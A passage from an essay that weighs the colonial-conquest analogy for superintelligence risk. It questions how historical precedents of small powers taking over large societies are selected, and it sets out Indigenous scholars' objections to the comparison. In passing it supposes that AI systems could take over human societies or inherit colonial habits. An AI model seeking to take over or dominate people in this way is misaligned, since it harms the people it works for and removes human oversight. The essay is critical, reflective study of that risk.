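A bigger problem is how people select their cases. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* pairs thirteen dangers of superintelligence with historical examples, including the colonisation of Australia, Pizarro's defeat of the Incas and the Scramble for Africa. Its purpose is to show that the dangers have precedents, so it collects cases that ended in harm. These cases show that small or distant powers can take over large societies, but not how often they try and fail. When someone asked Kokotajlo about failed conquistadors, he guessed that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the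 Americas and starved, and said he didn't know the full answer for the rest of the world. Cecil Rhodes also tried to get Bechuanaland and failed.

### Objections to the colonial analogy

Scientists searching for extraterrestrial life have drawn on colonial history for decades. Charbonneau's *Imaginative Cosmos* reports that NASA launched its first search on 12 October 1992, the 500th anniversary of Columbus's arrival in the Americas, and that astronomers were both attached to the comparison and uneasy about it.

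In 2018 one such project asked four scholars of Indigenous studies for advice. In *Indigenous Studies Working Group Statement*, Atalay, Lempert and colleagues (2021) object to the idea of "advanced" civilizations meeting less advanced ones, which they trace to colonial violence. Being very good at one thing, such as sending signals across space, doesn't make a society better at anything else. Lempert adds that Western science fiction nearly always assumes that aliens will kill or be killed, which he says projects colonial behavior onto other beings.

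The objection was originally about aliens, and it is strongest there because nobody knows how aliens would behave. It is weaker for AI, because developers train AI systems on human writing, much of it from colonial societies, and powerful companies and governments decide what the systems are for. Digital minds could therefore inherit colonial habits from their makers, as Pechawis fears. But the objection still counts against treating conquest as the natural result of any meeting between unequal powers.

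The analogy also puts all humans on the same side, though they are not equally powerless. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) uses "AI colonialism" to mean the present-day extraction of data and natural resources to build AI, with human institutions as the colonisers. Humans also own the machines for now, and Lewis and colleagues worry about people treating AI systems as slaves. If digital minds have interests of their own, humanity is currently the stronger party.

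Indigenous writers disagree about AI, and the *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Workshops Position Paper* says that there is no single Indigenous perspective. When Pechawis suggested to a mostly Native group of dinner guests that they might accept AIs as kin, most opposed the idea, some vehemently.

Another objection applies to any use of colonisation as a metaphor. The Scientific American interview *Cultural Bias Distorts the Search for Alien Life* cites the scholars Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang, who argue that decolonisation means undoing actual colonisation and that looser uses of the word weaken it. People who use the Sioux's history to think about the distant future can easily forget that the Sioux are still trying to get the Black Hills back.
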